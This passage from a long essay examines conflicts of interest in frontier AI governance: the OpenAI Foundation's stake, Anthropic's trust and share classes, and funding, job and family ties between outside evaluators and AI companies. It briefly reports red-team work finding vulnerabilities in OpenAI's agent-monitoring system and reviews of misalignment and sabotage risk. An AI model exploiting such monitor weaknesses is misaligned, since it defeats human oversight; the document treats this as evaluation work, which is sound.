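Even if no Foundation director owned shares, the Foundation itself would have a very large stake. At the reorganisation, OpenAI said the Foundation held about 26% of the company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion, with a right to more shares if the price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%. Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025) reported that the Foundation pledged $25 billion for work on health and AI safety.

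The Foundation's stake creates an institutional conflict on an unusual scale. If halting a release cut the company's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $13 billion on its original stake, more than half of the entire pledge. A director who is thinking about the vaccines that money could buy has a secondary interest, and it might influence her more easily than personal greed would, because she has no reason to feel ashamed of it.

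There are arguments for the stake. It gives the public a share in OpenAI's success, and a nonprofit without wealth of its own might depend on the company for its budget. The safety committee, too, may consider only the mission, so its members may not weigh the Foundation's portfolio when they decide on a release. But the Foundation could in principle sell many of its ordinary shares, invest elsewhere and still choose the board, because its power to appoint directors comes from a special class of stock.

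### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic separated the power to choose directors from the financial stake at the outset. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), an article from *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of the seven directors and can block some major decisions. Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", so the company has a say in who oversees it.

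The article criticized the secrecy of the Trust's terms. Four days later, Anthropic published the trust agreement with its stock-market listing documents. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock after the listing, with differing voting and financial rights.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
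| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Ordinary shares |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |

The trustees are the only people in this table who must have no financial interest. Class F and Class E shares have no financial value, but the founders also own ordinary shares, and employees commonly receive ordinary shares as part of their pay. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on the board, and the president, Daniela Amodei, chairs it. Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred shareholders elected, held a third seat before the listing, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Razavi is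 a partner at Spark Capital, an investor in Anthropic.

The Trust's independence depends on who can overrule it. Lawyers who helped design the Trust explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could intervene, and that the required supermajority would grow over time. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the listing documents that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that it would really run Anthropic only once enough founders had left. If that is right, the trustees, who hold no shares, have the final say only as long as enough shareholders allow it.

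Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a *controlled company*, meaning one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Such companies don't need a majority of independent directors, but they still need an independent audit committee.

### Jobs, suppliers and the share price

A ban on owning shares doesn't stop a trustee from later taking a job at the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Taking the job was not improper, and it isn't evidence that he acted differently as a trustee. But the move shows other trustees and management that a trustee can go straight from overseeing the company to working for it. A cooling-off period would address this with little downside, since it would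 only delay such moves.

The Trust also oversees a company whose suppliers are its investors and lenders. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, examines the financing agreements with Google, Amazon and the chipmaker Broadcom in Anthropic's listing papers. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt instead of cash as rent for chips. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out. Two other agreements let Dario Amodei vote the shares held by two charities.

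These arrangements are public, and a company that needs this much computing power has to raise the money somehow. But they make caution more expensive. If the Trust's directors held back a model for six months, Anthropic could miss a revenue target as well as lose sales. By early November it had committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing power, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A commitment that large would put pressure even on a director with no shares, because she would be responsible for a company that might not be able to pay its bills.

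Since Anthropic's listing, investors have also been able to respond to the board's decisions each day by buying or selling shares. The company sold its shares at $83 each, and trading was due to begin on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). One benefit of listing is more disclosure, because US law requires directors of listed companies to report their trades in the company's shares within two business days. Outsiders can now see whether a director sold shares before a worrying safety report came out, but they still can't see whether the share price influenced a vote.

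### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind and xAI have no separate owner with a public mission. DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes. Alphabet's directors owe their duties to Alphabet and its stockholders, and its charter does not require them to set profit aside when safety is at stake. Elon Musk runs xAI's parent, SpaceX, which is a Texas corporation, so Delaware's rules on conflicts do not govern its board.

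When an AI developer is part of a larger company, directors might feel less financial pressure to approve any one release, since Alphabet also earns money from search advertising and SpaceX from rockets and satellites. But AI safety is one of many issues these boards oversee, and directors chosen for other reasons may not know enough to challenge what the AI team tells them.

### Are directors without shares independent?

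OpenAI and Anthropic both present overseers without a financial interest as a safeguard. This helps because it removes the largest and most measurable personal stake. But in the experiments with buyers' and sellers' agents, those paid a flat fee still favoured their own side, and directors have several other reasons to favour theirs.

Board seats often come with fees, which can make up a larger share of a professor's income than a shareholding does of a billionaire's wealth, yet Nasdaq's independence test doesn't count them. Directors also have reputations to protect. A director who approved the last model will find it awkward to conclude that it was unsafe, while one known for warning about AI may find it awkward to approve the next.

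Conflicts of interest involving donors are easier to overlook. Two of the four trustees Kahn listed in October run nonprofits. Neil Buddy Shah heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security. Anthropic has said it will put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, separate from the Trust, that will donate to philanthropic organisations. If the fund gave money to a trustee's employer, the trustee would still pass a test that covers only personal stakes, because they would own no Anthropic shares. A sensible rule would also cover grants to employers.

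The best-known test of directors without shares came in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. The board reinstated him within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Many employees hoped to sell shares in a planned sale that valued the company at about $86 billion, but they also had other reasons to object, including loyalty to Altman and the board's failure to explain itself. The episode suggests that directors without shares may be willing to act against a company's commercial interests, but may not succeed if the people they depend on have shares.

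There is a respectable case for the opposite policy of giving directors plenty of shares. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued in 1976 that managers who own little of a company bear little of the cost of their decisions. Directors with nothing at stake may attend meetings, collect their fees and agree with management. Requiring them to hold shares for ten years would give them a strong reason to read the safety reports, question an overconfident chief executive and avoid a disaster that would ruin the company.

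This argument works for harms that the company would pay for, such as a faulty product that drives customers away. It fails when the harm could exceed the company's value. For example, a company worth $1 trillion might consider a release with a 99% chance of adding $50 billion to its value and a 1% chance of an accident that destroys the company and does $10 trillion of damage to everyone else. Shareholders would have an expected gain of $49.5 billion and an expected loss of $10 billion, for a net gain of $39.5 billion, while everyone else would have an expected loss of $100 billion. A director with shares would want to go ahead even if she considered the very long term, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. Shares are therefore a reasonable way to pay directors who oversee the business, but a bad way to pay those who decide whether a model is too dangerous to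 release.

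## What ties do outside evaluators have to the companies they assess?

A third-party evaluator needs money, skilled staff and access to unreleased models. Much of each comes from the frontier companies or from people who have worked for them or invested in them, so these ties are harder to avoid than owning shares in the company being evaluated.

### Donations and free tokens

Transluce, a nonprofit that OpenAI chose as one of its embedded assessors, publishes unusually exact figures on its income. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, OpenAI employees provided 6% of its revenue in 2025 and Anthropic employees provided 32%, all as unrestricted gifts from their personal holdings. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves and holds no equity in AI developers. It had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy in November 2026.

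People who worked for two companies Transluce might assess gave 38% of its income, and many of them probably own shares in their employer. Donors who make unrestricted gifts don't tell Transluce how to use the money, but they can decide not to give again. It is hard to say which way this would push Transluce's judgement. It assesses OpenAI while receiving five times as much from the staff of OpenAI's main rival as from OpenAI's own staff, and some donors may have given because they want someone to be tough on their own employer. The percentages also exclude gifts from people who had left an AI company before giving, even if they kept shares in it.

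METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it now cannot take donations made by their employees or at their direction. In an earlier fundraising post, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She listed such gifts among the incentives that could conflict with METR's work.

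METR accepts free *tokens*, the units in which AI companies measure and sell the use of their models. It calls the allowance significant and uses it for evaluations, research and engineering. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that an organisation that refuses cash but accepts tokens worth millions of dollars is not financially independent, because tokens are the main product these companies sell.

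I think this objection is half right.

An evaluator that gets free tokens to test a company's model is no more indebted to the company than a food inspector who doesn't pay for samples. Free tokens for METR's own research and engineering are a subsidy, because METR would otherwise have to buy them or do less of that work. The total value of those tokens each year, at list prices, would show how large the subsidy is.

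### Donors who also invest in AI companies

In 2021, Anthropic announced that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had led its first large funding round, and that the investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. All three also fund work on AI safety. METR names among its sources of support the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is Tallinn, and Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded. Moskovitz is a main funder of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which supported the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began.

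SE Gyges also describes an indirect tie through the RAND Corporation, a research institute, where a programme that Coefficient had funded gave METR $10 million. SE Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but concedes that this can't be proved. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic.

An Anthropic investor who funds METR could lose money if METR published something that badly damaged the company. Some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, which removes the personal gain. But those vehicles' budgets then depend on Anthropic's share price, much as the OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's.

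METR says independent funding helps keep its research accurate. It has a broad set of supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Its list of donors doesn't give amounts, though, so readers can't work out a percentage like Transluce's.

### Evaluators with something to sell

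Commercial evaluators normally charge the company they assess, and some have other business with it. Accenture, one of Anthropic's embedded evaluators, also helps clients adopt Anthropic's models. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude.

Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture probably passes that test, since it takes in roughly $70 billion a year and could survive without Anthropic. But an Accenture manager who sells projects built on Claude would not welcome a colleague's report that Claude was unsafe, and a test based on the whole firm's revenue would miss that pressure.

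*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) also warned that evaluations by private firms such as Scale AI could be biased, even when the firms act in good faith. Scale sold training data to AI developers and also ranked their models. Such a firm might favour its customers on purpose, or it might raise their scores unintentionally by writing test questions that resemble the data it sold them.

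Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's embedded assessors, has its own product, a monitoring tool called Watcher. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing only the finished model misses dangers that arise earlier, while the company is developing the model or using it internally. The argument is good, but it also supports a service that Apollo was preparing to provide.

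### When a developer owns part of the evaluator

Most rules about shares cover evaluators who own part of an AI company. Sometimes the AI company owns part of the evaluator.

In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Scale said it would remain independent and protect its customers' data. Google and OpenAI, which compete with Meta, reportedly cut back their work with Scale anyway.

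Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, is a more recent example. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, as part of a $50 million funding round led by Menlo Ventures, itself a large investor in Anthropic. In November 2026 OpenAI, whose main rival is Anthropic, named Goodfire as an embedded assessor.

Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic still holds that stake, how large it is, or whether it gives Anthropic any right to information about Goodfire's business. Goodfire has since raised more money, which would have reduced Anthropic's percentage unless Anthropic bought more shares. OpenAI presumably knew about the investment, since Goodfire had announced it publicly and OpenAI's protocols for assessors cover conflict disclosures.

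Anthropic's stake in Goodfire is a fairly minor problem while Goodfire assesses only OpenAI. If anything, it gives Goodfire a reason to be too harsh, and OpenAI, which would be hurt most by that, chose Goodfire itself. OpenAI might still use the stake to dismiss a critical finding as a rival's work. If Goodfire assessed Anthropic, it would be judging one of its own investors. Anthropic's no-equity rule for evaluators would not cover this, because Anthropic owns shares in the evaluator rather than the reverse.

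### FrontierMath and late disclosure

The best-known dispute over an evaluator's funding concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark of original and very difficult problems written by mathematicians. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, released it in November 2024, when the leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch revised its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

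In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained online that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role when they wrote their problems. Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and could see nearly all the problems and solutions except a set that Epoch was holding back. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them.

Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

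The funding itself was not unusual. Digital Trends' *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI* reported that Anthropic openly announced a programme in 2024 to pay outside developers for new benchmarks. Epoch was hurt because OpenAI, which paid for the test, could also see most of the answers, and because people who relied on the test learned this only after OpenAI had announced an impressive score. Nobody showed that OpenAI had trained on the problems, but the late disclosure made it reasonable to ask whether it had.

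Epoch promised to be open with contributors about funding and access from the start. When it later built a harder set of problems with OpenAI's money, it said publicly which part OpenAI could see and how many problems it was holding back. Epoch also ran its own test of o3 and published a result that was unhelpful to OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark. It reported in April 2025 that the version released to the public scored about 10%. The earlier figure could still have been accurate, because OpenAI had used a different version with more computing power and the set of problems had changed.

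### What a company can withhold, redact or end

Epoch's contract barred it from mentioning an important fact about its own work. METR has since negotiated better terms, and its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows how much difference those terms make.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times that rate would not have surprised them.

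According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR disclosed both. It told readers that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

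These rights solve Epoch's problem, because readers know that something is missing and roughly what it concerns. But readers still have to trust METR's account of what the evidence shows. METR itself wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up.

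Helping rivals to accelerate could be dangerous, which is a serious reason for keeping the evidence from the public but a weaker one for keeping it from a legislature. A confidential copy given to legislators might leak, but handing one over is very different from publishing it. In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report. On 4 December White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

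Redacting a report limits what readers learn, but withholding evidence from the evaluator is worse because the conclusion may then be wrong. Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests, although Brinsa reports that METR received more access than it expected. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models' capabilities and making them safe, before METR had reached a conclusion on this.

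The terms have varied between projects. For a smaller review in October, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Under the terms for embedded evaluators that Anthropic announced the same month, it has no veto and can require redactions only within categories set in advance, but according to EconoTimes, Anthropic decides what falls within them.

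An evaluator can challenge a company's redactions by assessing them publicly. METR (2026) had access to the unredacted version when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. It assessed whether Anthropic's stated reasons for the redactions were sound and whether the redactions reasonably balanced the company's interests against the public's. This check is useful, but it depends on the evaluator's willingness to displease the company. METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

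### Jobs in both directions

METR also disclosed that one member of the November team had been discussing a job with Anthropic. That person received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without the same conflict reviewed their work. Recusal would have avoided the conflict, but it could have removed much of such a small team's expertise.

Turning down the offer ended that conflict, but a more general one remains because METR recruits people who could otherwise work at frontier companies. It has to compete with those companies' pay, which Barnes called "skyrocketing." An assessor may want to be someone Anthropic would hire, even if they never apply for a job there.

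People move in both directions between AI companies and outside evaluators. Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. Page Hedley, who heads the evaluation organisation Guidelight, was once a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI. Going the other way, Wang went from Scale to Meta, and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. None of these moves was improper. Former employees often know where a company's weak points are, and a ban on hiring them would leave evaluators with few people who have trained a frontier model. But a researcher who expects to move again has a reason to stay on good terms with both evaluators and companies.

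### The critics' case

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) combines these ties in one argument about the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that called on companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between all of them. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. Bak-Coleman objects to the structure, whatever the individuals intend, and to the idea that a nonprofit intermediary is enough to earn public trust.

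The ties are mostly real, and several appear in the evaluators' own disclosures. But a map of the ties doesn't show how strong they are, since a donor who provides 1% of an evaluator's budget looks the same as one who provides half. The oil comparison is also imperfect, because an oil company gains when people think its product is harmless, whereas many of these donors think advanced AI could be catastrophic and have paid for research that supports that view. Such donors may be more likely to influence which dangers evaluators study than to make them lenient toward a company. That would resemble the pattern in the social media research discussed earlier.

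SE Gyges goes further, arguing that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic at all. The argument is partly about friendships and other personal ties, and partly about size, since METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. The hardest point to answer is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. SE Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. That might help, although METR would be choosing and paying its own reviewer.

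### What critical findings prove

Several of METR's reports on Anthropic are harsh, which suggests that these ties have not made it timid. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". In October, in the review that Anthropic could have vetoed, METR judged Anthropic's next report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

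In November METR disputed a more important claim, Anthropic's public statement in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of its report, Anthropic said the true figure was plausibly above two, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Only an evaluator with access to the private report could have compared it with the public claim.

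METR has criticised other companies too. It worked with the nonprofit Redwood Research to find vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting live systems, but METR had not verified the patches.

These findings are evidence of independence, because an evaluator whose ties had softened its judgement would be less likely to publish them. The strength of the evidence depends on how much less likely. To take invented numbers, if an independent evaluator would criticise a company's reasoning in eight reviews out of ten, and a softened one, which still wants to look credible, in four out of ten, then someone who started with even odds should think independence twice as likely as not after one critical review. If an independent evaluator would advise against a release in one review out of ten, and a softened one in one out of a hundred,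 a single review of that kind would raise even odds to ten to one. Criticism that does little harm to the company is therefore weak evidence of independence, because a softened evaluator might well publish it too.

Some of METR's criticism may have done Anthropic little harm. In May, and in both reviews of the August report, METR agreed that the risk was low, so none of these assessments gave Anthropic a reason to withdraw a model. The finding that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before supported Amodei's public call to slow the industry down. It also appeared two weeks before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, and investors might well have taken it as good news. Published reports also can't show which questions an evaluator decided not to ask.

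Anthropic gave METR much deeper access in August despite METR's harsh review in May. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had already described more access and editorial independence than in earlier work with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. So far, both criticism and access have increased. A harder test will come when an evaluator tells a company that a model it badly wants to release is too dangerous, and then asks for access again.

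## What do evaluators' own conflict rules require, and what do they miss?

Third-party evaluators have mostly written their own conflict-of-interest rules. The closest thing to a shared set is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so an organisation that has to meet the standard also leads the group that set it.

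### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their findings. Three of its requirements deal directly with conflicts:

- The company under evaluation must not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator" (requirement 2.2).
- The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy for its independent evaluations and follow it (2.3).
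- The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation (2.4). Specific items cover equity stakes, including a competitor's, and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

Only the first of these forbids a tie. Taking a fee from the assessed company doesn't seem to count as financial control, since Transluce wrote its policy to fit the standard and still allows itself to do paid evaluations. AEF-1 therefore leaves readers to judge how much most ties matter, and people in the coin-jar experiments were bad at judging this.

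### Three evaluators' policies

METR commits to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in the relevant report. It judges whether something is a conflict by what a reasonable outsider would think. Similarly, US federal judges must step aside whenever someone might reasonably question their impartiality. Such a test covers ties nobody thought to list, such as a close friendship or a half-promised job. But METR's own staff have to guess what an outsider would think, and people whose friends mostly work in AI may see nothing odd in a tie that would alarm a stranger.

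Transluce has a firmer rule, which bars anyone who works for an AI developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, from evaluating that developer's systems. Interests held through a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant also count. For other conflicts, Transluce can choose between recusal and extra scrutiny of the person's work. The automatic rule is easier to check than METR's test, but it depends on the term "significant financial interest", which the policy does not define. The policy does define "direct equity", which excludes diversified funds.

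Apollo Research asks for payment at market rates. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, as well as grants or investments from companies Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate. METR refuses the companies' money altogether, including fees. Apollo's position makes sense because a fair price creates less of a feeling of debt than a gift does. METR's also makes sense, because an evaluator that depends on fees needs its customers to come back.

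| Rules | People and bodies they cover | Interests | Period | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | The evaluator and staff on the evaluation | Control by the assessed company, equity, second jobs, other potential conflicts | The job question covers current jobs only | Control breaks the standard; the rest calls for disclosure |
| METR | METR's assessments of companies | Whatever would concern a reasonable outsider | None in its public summary | Mitigation if possible, otherwise disclosure |
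| Transluce | Employees, board members and supervised contractors who carry out or oversee an evaluation | Any potential conflict, with a stricter rule for jobs and significant financial interests | No look-back period | Recusal under the stricter rule; recusal or extra scrutiny otherwise |
| Apollo Research | Individual staff, and Apollo itself | Financial interests; result-dependent fees; outside grants and investments | None in its published norms | Recusal for individuals; Apollo declines the money |

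### Past jobs and job offers

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. The post answers people involved in the Forum, who had responded to the first post in the series by pointing to AEF-1. His main example is an invented evaluator who co-founded an AI company with his sister, then gave her his shares and left. His father invests in the company, and the father's charity funds the evaluator. During the evaluation, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, plus new shares. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of this.

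The specific questions seem to miss the job offer, but the general duty to disclose potential conflicts would surely cover it. The study of social media research described earlier suggests that a general duty isn't enough, since many authors left ties undeclared even though their journals set explicit time limits. Evaluators with vaguer instructions would probably leave out more.

The gap is clearest for jobs. The checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company or a direct competitor, so someone who left the company last month can answer no. *PNAS*, by contrast, asks its authors about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

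- In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator had been discussing a job there, and METR still answered "No" to the question about simultaneous work.
- A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist does not mention the earlier job.
- A co-author of Transluce's report on how models respond to mental-health problems had previously consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the safety documentation for GPT-4o, one of the models in the report.

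In the first example, METR's answer was accurate. To its credit, METR also separately disclosed the job talks, which the checklist should have required but didn't. The other two examples show ties that a question about past connections would have revealed. They don't show that either person's work was biased.

A former job can also leave legal obligations behind. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has written that she signed a release containing a non-disparagement clause when she left OpenAI. By her account, she assumed at the time that nobody could mean it to stop her from making true and reasonable criticisms. The checklist's question about current jobs would not have revealed this clause. OpenAI abandoned such clauses in 2024. Barnes also sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce real or perceived conflicts with METR's work.

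### Rivals' stakes and donors' holdings

Requirement 2.2 bars the company under evaluation, but not its rivals, from controlling the evaluator. The evaluator would have to disclose a rival's stake. Some medical bodies are stricter about ties to rivals. Under the joint rules of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, a panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

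This gap matters, but it worries me less than the one about jobs, because companies currently choose their own evaluators. OpenAI has good reason to object to an evaluator that Anthropic controls, but no company has the same reason to object to an evaluator who hopes to work for it.

Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 does not require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies. Even Transluce's figures would miss some stakes, because they count only gifts from developers' current employees. A donor who owned a large part of Anthropic but had never worked there would not appear in the percentages.

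One such donor could affect many evaluations. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with their models. The companies did 68% of the evaluations themselves. Funding for the outside evaluations came from a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was more concentrated than expected by chance.

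### The September 2026 letter

The Forum set out stronger conditions for evaluators working inside companies in an open letter on 18 September. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has more than 100 signatories, among them the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluation organisations, all signing in a personal capacity. The letter has five conditions:

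1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate potential conflicts. Frontier companies should not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings.
2. Companies should bring in several evaluators with different viewpoints and expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms, and able to speak directly to the company's board. Companies may redact findings only for a limited time and for specified reasons, such as security or privacy.
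4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and funding should be secure enough to survive them.
5. Evaluators should have the access of a highly privileged employee, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The first condition closes the gap about rivals by ruling out ownership or governance by any frontier company. It would also seem to exclude Accenture from assessing Anthropic, because the two have a joint business group.

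An evaluator's interest in future access is harder to manage. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with the fear of not being asked back, and this is largely true of any disclosure rule, since every evaluator would have to make the same declaration. The letter's fourth condition partly addresses the problem, but it specifies protections only against lawsuits and loss of funding. A company could honour both and still invite someone else next time.

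The letter does not mention relatives or former jobs, and it presents AEF-1 as one example of standards that still need far more work. Some signatories also stand to gain from its main demand, because the organisations they run would have more work and influence if every frontier company had to embed evaluators.

### How often do reports mention conflicts?

Until recently, evaluation reports almost never disclosed how the evaluators were chosen, who paid them or what conflicts of interest they had. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to 2025, some by the developers and some by outsiders, and scored each from 0 to 2 on how fully it reported nine kinds of information. Integrity, the category that covers these disclosures, averaged 0.15, the lowest of the nine, while reporting on the evaluation's scope averaged 1.25.

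Only three reports, all from developers, gave any information on integrity, and it mostly concerned the people who provided human scores for comparison rather than the evaluators. Every report in the sample by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute scored zero. Staufer and colleagues also checked 21 laws, policies and guidelines, and found that eight, including METR's own guidance, required or recommended reporting this information.

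A zero means that the report didn't address conflicts of interest, whether or not anyone had one. Readers therefore can't tell whether an evaluator had no ties or never checked for them. All these reports came out before AEF-1, and METR's later reports include its checklist. Despite its gaps, the standard has probably improved on earlier practice.

### Marriages and friendships

AEF-1 covers shares that an evaluator's spouse or dependant owns directly. It has no specific question about a spouse's job, a sister's shares or a close friend at the company.

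A 2026 case shows why a spouse's job can matter. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported for Axios that a lead outside investigator of the incident was married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR's spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had finished.

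The timing matters because an investigator married to a sitting director would have been judging an organisation that their spouse helped to run. A US federal judge in that position has to withdraw from the case. According to METR, the investigation and the directorship did not overlap. The reply leaves open whether Christiano and OpenAI were already discussing the seat during the investigation, which would resemble a pending job offer. Christiano also had an older tie to OpenAI as a former employee. None of this is evidence that the investigation was lenient.

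The written rules would handle such a case unevenly. The AEF-1 job question would not cover it, because the question is limited to the evaluation staff's own jobs. Transluce's policy treats the OpenAI Foundation as part of OpenAI, but a spouse's seat on its board would trigger automatic recusal only if it amounted to a significant financial interest. METR's outsider test would work best here, because most outsiders would want to know about a spouse's board seat, including one still under discussion.

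Friendships are more common and harder to define. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that METR shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the accounting profession's rules would probably require auditors to withdraw over ties like these, such as having lived with or dated someone at the company.

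Regulators have punished auditors for personal ties to clients. In 2016 the accounting firm EY paid $9.3 million to settle two US Securities and Exchange Commission cases over its audit partners' personal relationships with clients' staff. One case involved a romance, and the other an unusually close friendship that included trips and entertainment that EY paid for.

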